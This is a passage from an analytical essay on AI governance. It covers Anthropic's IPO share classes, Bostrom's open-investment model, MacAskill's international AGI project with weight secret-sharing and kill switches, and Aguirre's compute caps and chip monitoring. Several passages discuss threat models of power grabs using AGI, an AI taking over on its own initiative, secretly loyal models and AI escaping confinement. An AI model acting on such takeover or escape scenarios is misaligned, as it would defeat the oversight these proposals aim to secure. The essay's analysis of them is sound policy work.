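Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the offering was roughly 6 per cent of it. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares, which brings the total to about 8 per cent. Even if investors from one country had bought every share in the public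 offering, they would have held far less than Bostrom's 20 per cent limit.

The first buyers were less international than he would have wanted. Economía Digital's *Anthropic se estrena por todo lo alto* (2026) reported that about 1,200 institutions applied for shares and more than half received none. 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the allocation strongly favoured American investors and that most European applicants got nothing. Individual investors did somewhat better, receiving about 15 per cent of the offering, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026) had reported in October that the company was considering giving them up to 20 per cent.

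Investors who missed the offering could still buy shares on the stock exchange, though by the end of the first day the price was about 17 per cent higher than the first buyers had paid. In this sense the listing opened ownership to a much wider public, and it let people invest directly in a company whose main business is developing frontier models.

It did not give that public control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of share:

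| Class | Holder | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
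| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and their task is to keep it to its public purpose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The founders' single share controls the election of all the directors the trust does not choose. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, and they could not vote to enforce or abandon Anthropic's safety pledges.

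The prospectus warns public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' control has two exceptions. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among the class A votes. The share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

By Bostrom's own inequality measure, the founders' majority removes nearly all of the model's advantage in the distribution of votes. Suppose class A votes are spread across the world as evenly as shares in general, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. This is generous to the model, because the founders own about 240 million class A shares each. Class A votes make up only 49.9 per cent of the total, so the coefficient for all votes is 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955. That is practically the same as the 0.96 for an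 American government project, although profits would still be more widely shared.

The arrangement exists to prevent investors who care only about profit from taking over a company whose legal purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity. It also means that a pension fund, or a foreign government worried about AI, can share in Anthropic's profits but cannot influence how the company develops the technology. Bostrom's argument that investment would give rivals a voice therefore holds only if investors get voting rights as well as a financial stake.

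Concentrated control is also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. If investors continue to accept these terms, later AI listings may be no more democratic. One feature of the prospectus partly resembles Bostrom's ideal of charitable ownership. Anthropic put about 5 per cent of the company into its Public Benefit Fund, although these shares have no votes and the fund is not an outside organisation.

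The listing tested only the ownership part of the model, not whether the government would leave Anthropic alone if its technology became decisive.

### The profit motive and public-spirited investors

On the forum LessWrong, readers of Bostrom's paper raised further objections, and he answered many of them. One reader argued that profit can lead people inside companies to act against the public interest, as in the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Bostrom replied that officials in governments, universities and charities also misuse their positions, so critics need to show that companies are worse. He added that governments could forbid profitable but harmful uses of AI without departing from his model.

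Shareholders might also restrain a company, because a disaster would hurt them in ways that dividends could not make up for. Bostrom thinks this could give their interests besides profit more weight than in an ordinary firm. A company chartered for public benefit could go further and give up profit for its mission. This would work best if one company's restraint reduced the total danger. But Bostrom points out that when several companies compete, another may sell the product that the careful one refused to make.

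In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (*Management Science*, 2025), the economist Joshua Gans models a closely related problem. He assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for safe products even if they earn less. These assumptions favour the funders, yet Gans concludes that the organisation they create could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products made by for-profit firms. It could reduce the use of those products only by competing with them once they were on sale, which would be prohibitively expensive, so it would not deter the firms from developing them.

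An invented example shows why such competition is expensive. Suppose each user values an unrestricted product at $100 a month and a safe one at $80, and each product costs $10 to supply. The for-profit firm can cut its price to $10 and still cover its costs, which leaves the user $90 better off. To match that, the funders would have to give the safe product away and pay each user $10 a month. They would lose $20 per user a month, or $240 billion a year on a billion users.

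Gans's conclusion seriously weakens the case that charities, trusts or ethical shareholders could make OGI-N safe on their own. It matters less if the host government bans the harmful products, because the funders then don't have to outbid the companies that sell them. It also matters less in OGI-1, where the government suppresses competitors. But in both cases safety comes mainly from the government's rules rather than from wide ownership.

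### Rewarding the people who took the risk

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected to giving founders and early investors an enormous windfall for building a technology that may endanger everyone. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion. At the November offering price, the company was worth about 1,500 times as much, although later share issues had reduced early investors' stakes.

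Bostrom answered that people had invested under existing rules and that there should be a presumption against taking their gains afterwards. He thinks moral criticism may be better than confiscation. Governments could also tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. He would rule out rates near 100 per cent because they would amount to seizure.

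This answer works better for past investments than for future ones. People deciding today whether to start an AI company can see that the rules will protect whatever they gain, even if the company makes catastrophe more likely. Liability for near-disasters, which another reader proposed, would change that incentive without confiscating anything after the fact.

Open global investment could also lock in early ownership. The measures that stop a government from seizing AGI Corp also make it harder for later generations to change who owns it. If AGI produced most of the world's income, who owned shares in a few early years could shape how wealth was distributed for a very long time. Ordinary taxes could soften this effect, unless the owners had become powerful enough to block them.

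### When the company becomes more powerful than the state

Another reader thought the proposal would let the companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that governments would still regulate them, and might even partner with them. He also sees value in defending an arrangement close to the present one, because nationalisation could make matters worse. But he says the details of regulation are outside the scope of his paper, so the model leaves most of the work of making AGI safe to institutions he does not design.

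He recognises that ordinary lawmaking could be too slow. If AI improved very quickly, people would have to make many decisions by judgement instead of waiting for new rules. He suggests that the company could meet regularly with a government task force, or that officials could work inside the company. The faster events move, he writes, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the people in charge.

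The same reader asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answers that under his model either the company or the host government can veto a project, whereas a government laboratory needs only the government's approval. He adds that officials could watch companies closely for signs of a power grab, and that a government laboratory might attempt one too. He admits that the comparison is complicated, and that his model includes no special safeguard against an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative.

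Giving both the company and the government a veto is safer than giving one to either alone, as long as each can enforce its own. A company planning to seize power would not submit its plan for approval, so the government would have to discover the plan in time and still be strong enough to intervene. Shareholders would be even less able to help, because their votes have force only as long as people obey the courts. The vetoes also offer no protection if company and government leaders decide to take power together, and the close cooperation Bostrom recommends for fast-moving situations would give them more opportunity to do so.

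## A joint AI project run by several governments

One way to reduce the risk of a company and its host government seizing power together is to bring other governments into the project, where they can see what it is doing and refuse to cooperate. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has set out an unusually detailed plan for this. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites.

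### How Intelsat worked

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat began. In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy promised a global satellite system. The United States led in this technology and could have built the system alone. But Kennedy's government wanted to win over developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a monopoly that served only rich ones. Congress therefore created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states. The network reached every continent five years later, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

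Members put in capital, paid for what they used and received a return on their investment. Their votes depended on their use of the system, which the founders at first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and it was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. The United States could settle routine business alone, but for 14 kinds of important decision it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent of the total votes, including at least some Europeans. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

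The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the terms were temporary and everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Competition from these systems and from fibre-optic cables later made Intelsat much less important, and it became a private company in 2001.

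### Why CERN is a poor model

A more familiar name for a joint project is "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. But people use the name for very different plans. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites the Simon Institute, a think tank, which counted 14 proposals and three existing projects. Some would test models for safety, some would give Europe its own compute, and some would build frontier models. Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the designs also differ on whether the project would absorb private development or run alongside it.

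For a race, the most important difference between proposals for a joint project is whether the project would replace competing ones or add to them. MacAskill wants one project to replace the race among its members. Pataki and Reddel, in *EU needs a CERN moment*, want the European Union to spend €30–35 billion so that Europe has a say in how AI develops. Their project might produce valuable public research, but by itself it would add a competitor and put no limit on the others.

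Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN is a poor precedent for building frontier models. CERN's physics research has little military use, so rivals can work there together, whereas frontier AI is a strategic asset that they would try to steal. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, a private contractor does the work, and allies who pay more get more access. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

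### MacAskill's design

MacAskill sets a high bar for AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It must do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, and do them more cheaply than human experts. His project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It has these main features:

- Nine states found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence closely. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry.
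- Other countries may join later, including China. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its importance in making chips, because MacAskill thinks China would then be more likely to join.
- Members stop training frontier models on their own. Under his draft treaty, any training run above 10^27 FLOP needs the project's approval, along with checks that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research.
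- The project hires one or more existing AI companies and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.
- The United States receives 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing get 10 per cent, half of it in equal portions and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.
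- Half of the data centres are in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches.
- The project encrypts its models' weights and gives each founder a part. Decrypting them takes the agreement of six founders.
- The terms are interim. Permanent ones must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

A country outside the project is in good standing if it verifiably does no frontier training without permission and does not attack members. In return, it gets its share of the equity, cheap access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

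MacAskill suggests splitting the weights using a cryptographic method called secret sharing. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, a very large number. It would then choose a curve that passes through the key at a known position and takes exactly six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Each founder would receive a different point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key. Five founders would learn nothing about the key, because their points would fit every possible key equally well.

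### Who could outvote whom

The United States could decide most questions alone, because most questions need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. MacAskill doesn't make clear which shares carry votes, so it is uncertain how much the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States.

He makes votes proportional to equity but gives companies no votes, so the votes attached to any shares a company buys might disappear from the total. He also doesn't specify whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, and many of those countries would not be members. The table shows how the American share changes if only voting shares count.

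| Who buys the 23% on sale | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Total votes | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

If countries buy all the shares on sale and every share is voted, the United States has 52 votes out of 100 and needs about 15 more for a major decision. Those 15 votes are about 31 per cent of everyone else's votes, almost the same proportion as it needed under Intelsat's interim agreements.

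If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, 77 votes remain. Two thirds of 77 is 51.3, so the United States could reach that threshold with its own 52 votes, and only the six-founder rule would restrain it. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent.

Other countries could bring the American share below two thirds by buying a little over 1 per cent of the equity if the reserved 10 per cent carries votes, or more than 11 per cent if it doesn't. MacAskill could also count companies' shares in the total even though nobody votes them. The United States would then always need about 15 votes from other countries.

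Under the six-founder rule, New Zealand's vote counts as much as the United States'. To pass a major decision, the United States needs five other founders to agree. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand provide only four, so it must also persuade at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four could block any major decision by refusing together. MacAskill chose them as founders for their importance to the chip industry, which would give them some means of defending their right to block decisions.

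But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the six-founder rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought everything on sale, the United States could then choose the principles the AI must follow, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty. The omission may be an oversight, because he intends the draft to spell out the main proposal, but it would remove the most important limit on American power.

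Countries outside the founding group would have much less influence. Even if they bought the whole 23 per cent and voted the reserved 10 per cent, they would have 33 votes out of 100. They would need more than 33.3 to block a major decision that the founders all supported.

MacAskill's list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run, though it includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and choosing the company that builds it. The members could write conditions for pausing into a separate safety policy for development, which needs two thirds of the votes. Unless they did, the United States alone would control how fast the project moved.

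### Using a monopoly to prevent dictatorship

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on building AGI, so that it could slow down, if only for a few months at a time, once AI began to improve itself rapidly. The project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that to get more control over when to stop and start. He expects a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than one country would, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks.

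A companion paper, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why such checks could matter. The project that builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might disarm every other military and stop anyone from building a rival AI. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. How likely this is depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much the project needs from outsiders.

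The paper prefers a democratic coalition to a project run by all countries, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. It also calculates that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. But this counts formal representation. If the president directs the American votes, one person could settle every routine question in MacAskill's project, however many voters that person represents.

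Another argument in the paper counts against a joint project. Of the possible builders of AGI, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government is stronger and can watch it or take it over. No higher authority can do this to a government project. Other countries could still threaten it with war or withhold chip-making equipment, but an alliance would be harder to threaten and might control the whole chip supply chain. A joint project would therefore face weaker outside checks, and its safety would depend on members being able to restrain each other.

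Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this trade-off in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and guess, with little confidence, that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have experts who can spot misconduct elsewhere, such as a model that is secretly loyal to a small group. They also have a reason to sell their best systems instead of keeping them. A single project could adopt rules with similar effects, but it could later drop them, whereas a company that ignores competition loses customers. The two writers ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power".

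They also expect a merger to bring smaller benefits than its supporters hope. Governments could regulate the race between Western companies, and companies sometimes compete to appear safer. A single project might not move faster, since bureaucracy could cancel the advantage of combining compute.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest two arrangements between full competition and full merger. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with many companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI, but the leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best model, which would limit its lead. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either approach matters more than the number of projects.

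Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in return for a project that can stop.

MacAskill only tentatively prefers an international project to well-regulated private companies, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because he now thinks that AI may improve itself less dramatically and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the papers, describes most of them as work in progress from a line of research the organisation doesn't plan to continue.

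### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield is more favourable to a joint project, which he describes as a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He presents it as one of four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. The others are national regulation of frontier training, an international agency that checks this regulation, and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries without such regulation.

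He ranks this allied project against a private one and a purely national one, with 1 as the best rank and 3 as the worst.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on five of the seven properties, but the ranks are his own judgements, are unweighted, and don't show how large the differences are. The project ranks last on feasibility, which could outweigh everything else, because a project that governments never create provides none of the other benefits.

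Belfield thinks the United States would probably make the project's decisions itself and only inform or consult its allies, who could complain or leave if they disagreed. The threat of leaving gives the allies influence while the project needs their money, chips and researchers, but much less once AGI exists, which is when misuse would be most dangerous. MacAskill's voting rules give allies more formal power, so the United States may be less willing to accept those rules.

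Belfield's route to a joint project is more gradual. A pilot would train one frontier model, and every year or two the partners would decide whether to pay for a larger one. Private developers would join once chip makers began to give the project priority over other buyers. Governments could start without committing to the whole plan, but companies would keep racing until the last stages.

### Whether the United States would agree

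The United States would gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips from a joint project. Its allies could also apply pressure by threatening to supply China or to build their own AGI together. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-making machines that nobody can currently replace, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. MacAskill admits that many such demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood". Belfield doubts that a rival allied project would be credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China.

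MacAskill expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is near, because any country left out might lose all its power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to keep seeing AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing costs would be a larger part of a joint project's appeal, and the US would have less reason to give up control.

Companies are another obstacle, because a ban on private frontier training would threaten the main business of any AI developer that did not win the contract. *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* rates existing companies' likely openness to an Intelsat for AGI as low, and to the two versions of Bostrom's share-ownership model as medium or better. The ratings are opinions, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer selling shares to risking its main business.

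The project might also come too late. Intelsat took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement, even though the group of allies was small and the government was in a hurry. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update gives 2027 as the likely date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. MacAskill's answer is to work out the details now, in case some event suddenly changes what politicians will accept. This is sensible, since preparation takes few resources, but a coalition would still have to agree on money, sites and security after the event.

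He hopes to limit bureaucracy by giving allies influence over only a few decisions. This makes the project faster and more attractive to the United States, but it also leaves the United States to make all the other decisions alone.

### What China would gain

China could buy shares in MacAskill's project, but even if it bought all those on sale, its 23 votes and its part of the reserved equity would not let it block a decision the founders agreed on. To stay outside in good standing, it would have to give up its own frontier training. In return, it would get a promise from a coalition that might soon be too powerful to be forced to keep it.

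In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, potentially a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They were criticising a project run by the United States alone. But Chinese leaders might see little difference if the United States had 52 per cent of the votes in a joint project and its allies had most of the rest, especially if the project openly aimed for a decisive lead.

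Hadshar and Davidson also worry that a single Western project would prompt China to merge its own developers, try harder to steal model weights or blockade Taiwan. If China sped up as much as the United States did, the Western lead would not grow, and the project would have less time to slow down than MacAskill hopes.

Belfield thinks an alliance would alarm China less than an American project would. Several governments and companies would find it harder to hide a training run or agree on a surprise attack, and the partners could show China some of their risk assessments. This might ease China's fear of a sudden strike, but it would do less to ease its fear of permanent weakness, because the project depends on continuing to keep the best chips from China. Belfield thinks the risk of theft makes a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

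### Security and the kill switches

Including more governments gives spies more targets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime atomic bomb project. Belfield also wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a capable state. Proper protection might require strict vetting and work in cramped, windowless rooms without personal devices, which could drive researchers away. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from than several, but would also attract more serious attacks.

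In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader thought a multinational project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading. According to a reply on the report's behalf, the project could limit membership, impose strict security on its contractors, and share less than Intelsat, which gave members all its inventions and technical data. Some spread might also be good, according to the same reply, because it would make power less concentrated.

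Splitting the weights among the founders protects stored copies from thieves and from any single member. But a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights on its own machines to run the model. Officials who controlled an American data centre could try to copy the weights then, or seize the building and keep the system running. The rule that six founders can decrypt the weights might also worry the US government, because six allies could do so without American consent and run the model in their half of the data centres.

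If the United States did seize the system, the kill switches would be the allies' last defence. MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, the switches would share a weakness of Buterin's soft pause, because a mistake, a hack or a quarrel in any of the nine founding countries could shut the system down. If each founder independently had a 2 per cent chance a year of causing such a shutdown, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 per cent a year. Requiring several founders to act together would make such shutdowns rarer, but it would give the United States more time to copy the weights elsewhere and more chance to persuade or threaten an ally into holding back.

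Even a leader with sole control might hesitate to shut down the data centres. Doing so could damage the leader's own economy and end an alliance the country relied on for its defence, and the leader might have to decide using uncertain intelligence about what the Americans were doing.

MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. He offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the processors and can destroy only its own. This would prevent one country from stopping the whole project. But it would be a poor defence against a seizure of the American data centres, because allies who destroyed their own processors would leave the United States with the only working ones.

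### When the interim terms run out

MacAskill favours temporary terms because nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people might do better later with help from advanced AI. In *How to make the future better*, he recommends that any important new institution of this kind should need reauthorisation after a set period, and gives Intelsat as an example.

Renegotiation would also allow each country's voting power to change. Forethought wants voting power to be fixed, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed, a problem the paper does not resolve.

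Intelsat is weaker evidence that the United States would give up control of AGI. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat when its technological lead was shrinking, and owning satellites gave it little power to refuse. AGI could instead increase the American lead. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control.

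Five years could also be too long. If superintelligence followed AGI within months, the interim voting rules would apply for the whole period in which the project might become a world government. The draft treaty allows an expert committee to decide when AGI has arrived, but does not specify who would appoint the committee or what happens if the member governments reach the deadline without agreeing on new terms.

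If the old terms continued after the deadline, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to compromise. It would have more reason to negotiate if the project lost its authority on that date instead. The founders could add to this pressure by locking the weights again at the deadline until six founders supplied their parts of the key. But this would work only if nobody had kept an unencrypted copy and the United States still considered itself bound by the treaty.

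## Banning superintelligence while keeping weaker AI

MacAskill's joint project would eventually build superintelligence, with several governments in charge of it. Two other plans would have governments forbid superintelligence and leave weaker AI in many hands. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that could replace people and developing AI as a tool instead. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

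### What the plans forbid and allow

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties whose initials spell the name:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight. A self-driving car has this property, but OpenAI's GPT-4 did not.
- **Generality:** it can do many kinds of task, including some its developers did not train it for. GPT-4 had this property. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
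- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold and OpenAI's later model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre thinks people can manage AI that has one or two of these properties, though AI with two requires much more care. AI with all three could replace people outright, so his rules get stricter with each added property. Some of the rules require a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough.

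| Tier | System | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus a kill switch nobody can remove |
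| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The third tier would allow developers to build AGI only if they can guarantee that the risk stays within an authorised limit. Aguirre thinks nobody can do this at present, so in practice the rule would be a ban. It might also ban systems that people already use, leaving only weaker ones, because the progress of OpenAI's research agents suggests that leading models are already strong in all three properties.

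A large industry would remain. The online edition of *Keep The Future Human* argues that companies would put their resources into improving and specialising smaller systems, which would still need huge numbers of chips.

Besides superintelligence, *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI that improves other AI at machine speed and AI that can break out of the computers its developers confine it to. Governments would pass these laws at home immediately, then build international institutions to stop rival states or rogue developers from undoing them. ControlAI does not object to AI in general, and its director discusses the benefits of narrow AI, as well as the case against self-improving systems, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

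Aguirre describes ControlAI's plan as more centralised than his own, because a single international body would carry out all frontier development. He would support that plan too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his.

### The compute caps

Nobody can measure superintelligence precisely, so Aguirre proposes that governments limit compute instead. They would cap training a model at 10^27 FLOP and running it at 10^20 FLOP per second. The second cap is meant to stop AI from working too fast for people to supervise. Companies would have to report anything above a hundredth of either cap.

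The training cap equals the threshold above which MacAskill's project would have to approve a run. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no model had been trained with that much compute. By his rough figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips together perform about 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the model's output. This closes a loophole in which a company trains a small model on the answers of a large one and reports only the small model's compute. If the large model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 10^26, the small one counts as 9 × 10^26. But he exempts trial models that human researchers discard. A company could train 50 experimental models, learn from all of them and count only the last, so the caps would do little to slow the search for more efficient methods.

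### Liability, licences and a treaty

Aguirre would begin with liability, because courts can apply it before a new regulator exists. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Anyone who created or hosted a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they were not at fault. Liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from a cloud company if the developer had gone bankrupt. Executives and directors could face personal penalties, including criminal ones in the worst cases.

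Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, reliably controllable, or trained and run with less than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. This would give companies a reason to leave out a dangerous property. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work before it did any harm, which helps with disasters too large for any company to pay for.

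Licensing would follow the tiers in the table. An international ban would take four steps:

1. The American government asks companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips.
2. Within about a year, it requires companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chip makers to add controls to their hardware.
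3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate a treaty. They create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and restrict sales of high-end chips to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report directly to the new agency, and the limits that members agree on become law in each country.

During the first step, the United States would warn other countries that it might lift its pause if they did not follow. This would give them a reason to act, but it also means American companies could resume the race within months.

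### How governments would enforce a cap

Enforcement would start with counting advanced chips. So few companies make them that a regulator could record each one at the factory and follow it through later sales. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also recommends that states monitor shipments and keep inventories, mainly to stop terrorists from getting chips.

Timing a chip's replies to messages could help a regulator verify where the chip is. The regulator sends a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

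Companies would report how much computation their chips did, at first as quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Aguirre also proposes that the hardware enforce some of the rules. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit cluster size, or it might stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue.

Inspectors would still have to check the reports. Suppose a registered data centre can perform 10^20 FLOP per second, and its electricity use shows that it ran at full speed for 30 days. It performed about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company reported only 1.5 × 10^26, it would have to explain the missing 1.1 × 10^26, because ten months of unreported computing at that rate would be enough for a forbidden training run. This method works only at sites the inspectors know about, which is why the count of chips is important.

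### How a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute cap allows more capable models each year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer who stays under 10^27 FLOP three years from now could train a model that would take 8 × 10^27 FLOP today. To keep the original limit on ability, the agency would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP by then.

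Progress could be faster. Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He writes that if the same were true of the most capable AI, a compute limit would not be useful for very long. The table shows how much today's cap would permit in later years, as a multiple of what it permits now.

| Years from now | Compute needed halves yearly | Compute needed falls 2.5 times yearly |
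|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 98 |

At the faster rate, a system that now takes the full 10^27 FLOP would take only about 10^25 after five years, barely enough to require reporting. Hardware costs are also falling, by about 30 per cent a year according to Aguirre. Combined with a yearly halving in the compute needed, this would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $43 million in three years.

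These calculations assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale and much more at large scale. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Small developers might therefore catch up more slowly than the table implies. But Aguirre's cap allows very large runs, so the biggest companies would still benefit from most of these improvements.

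### What the pretraining data show

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, partly to support limits that companies could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures bear on how fast training is improving. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers also express loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations.

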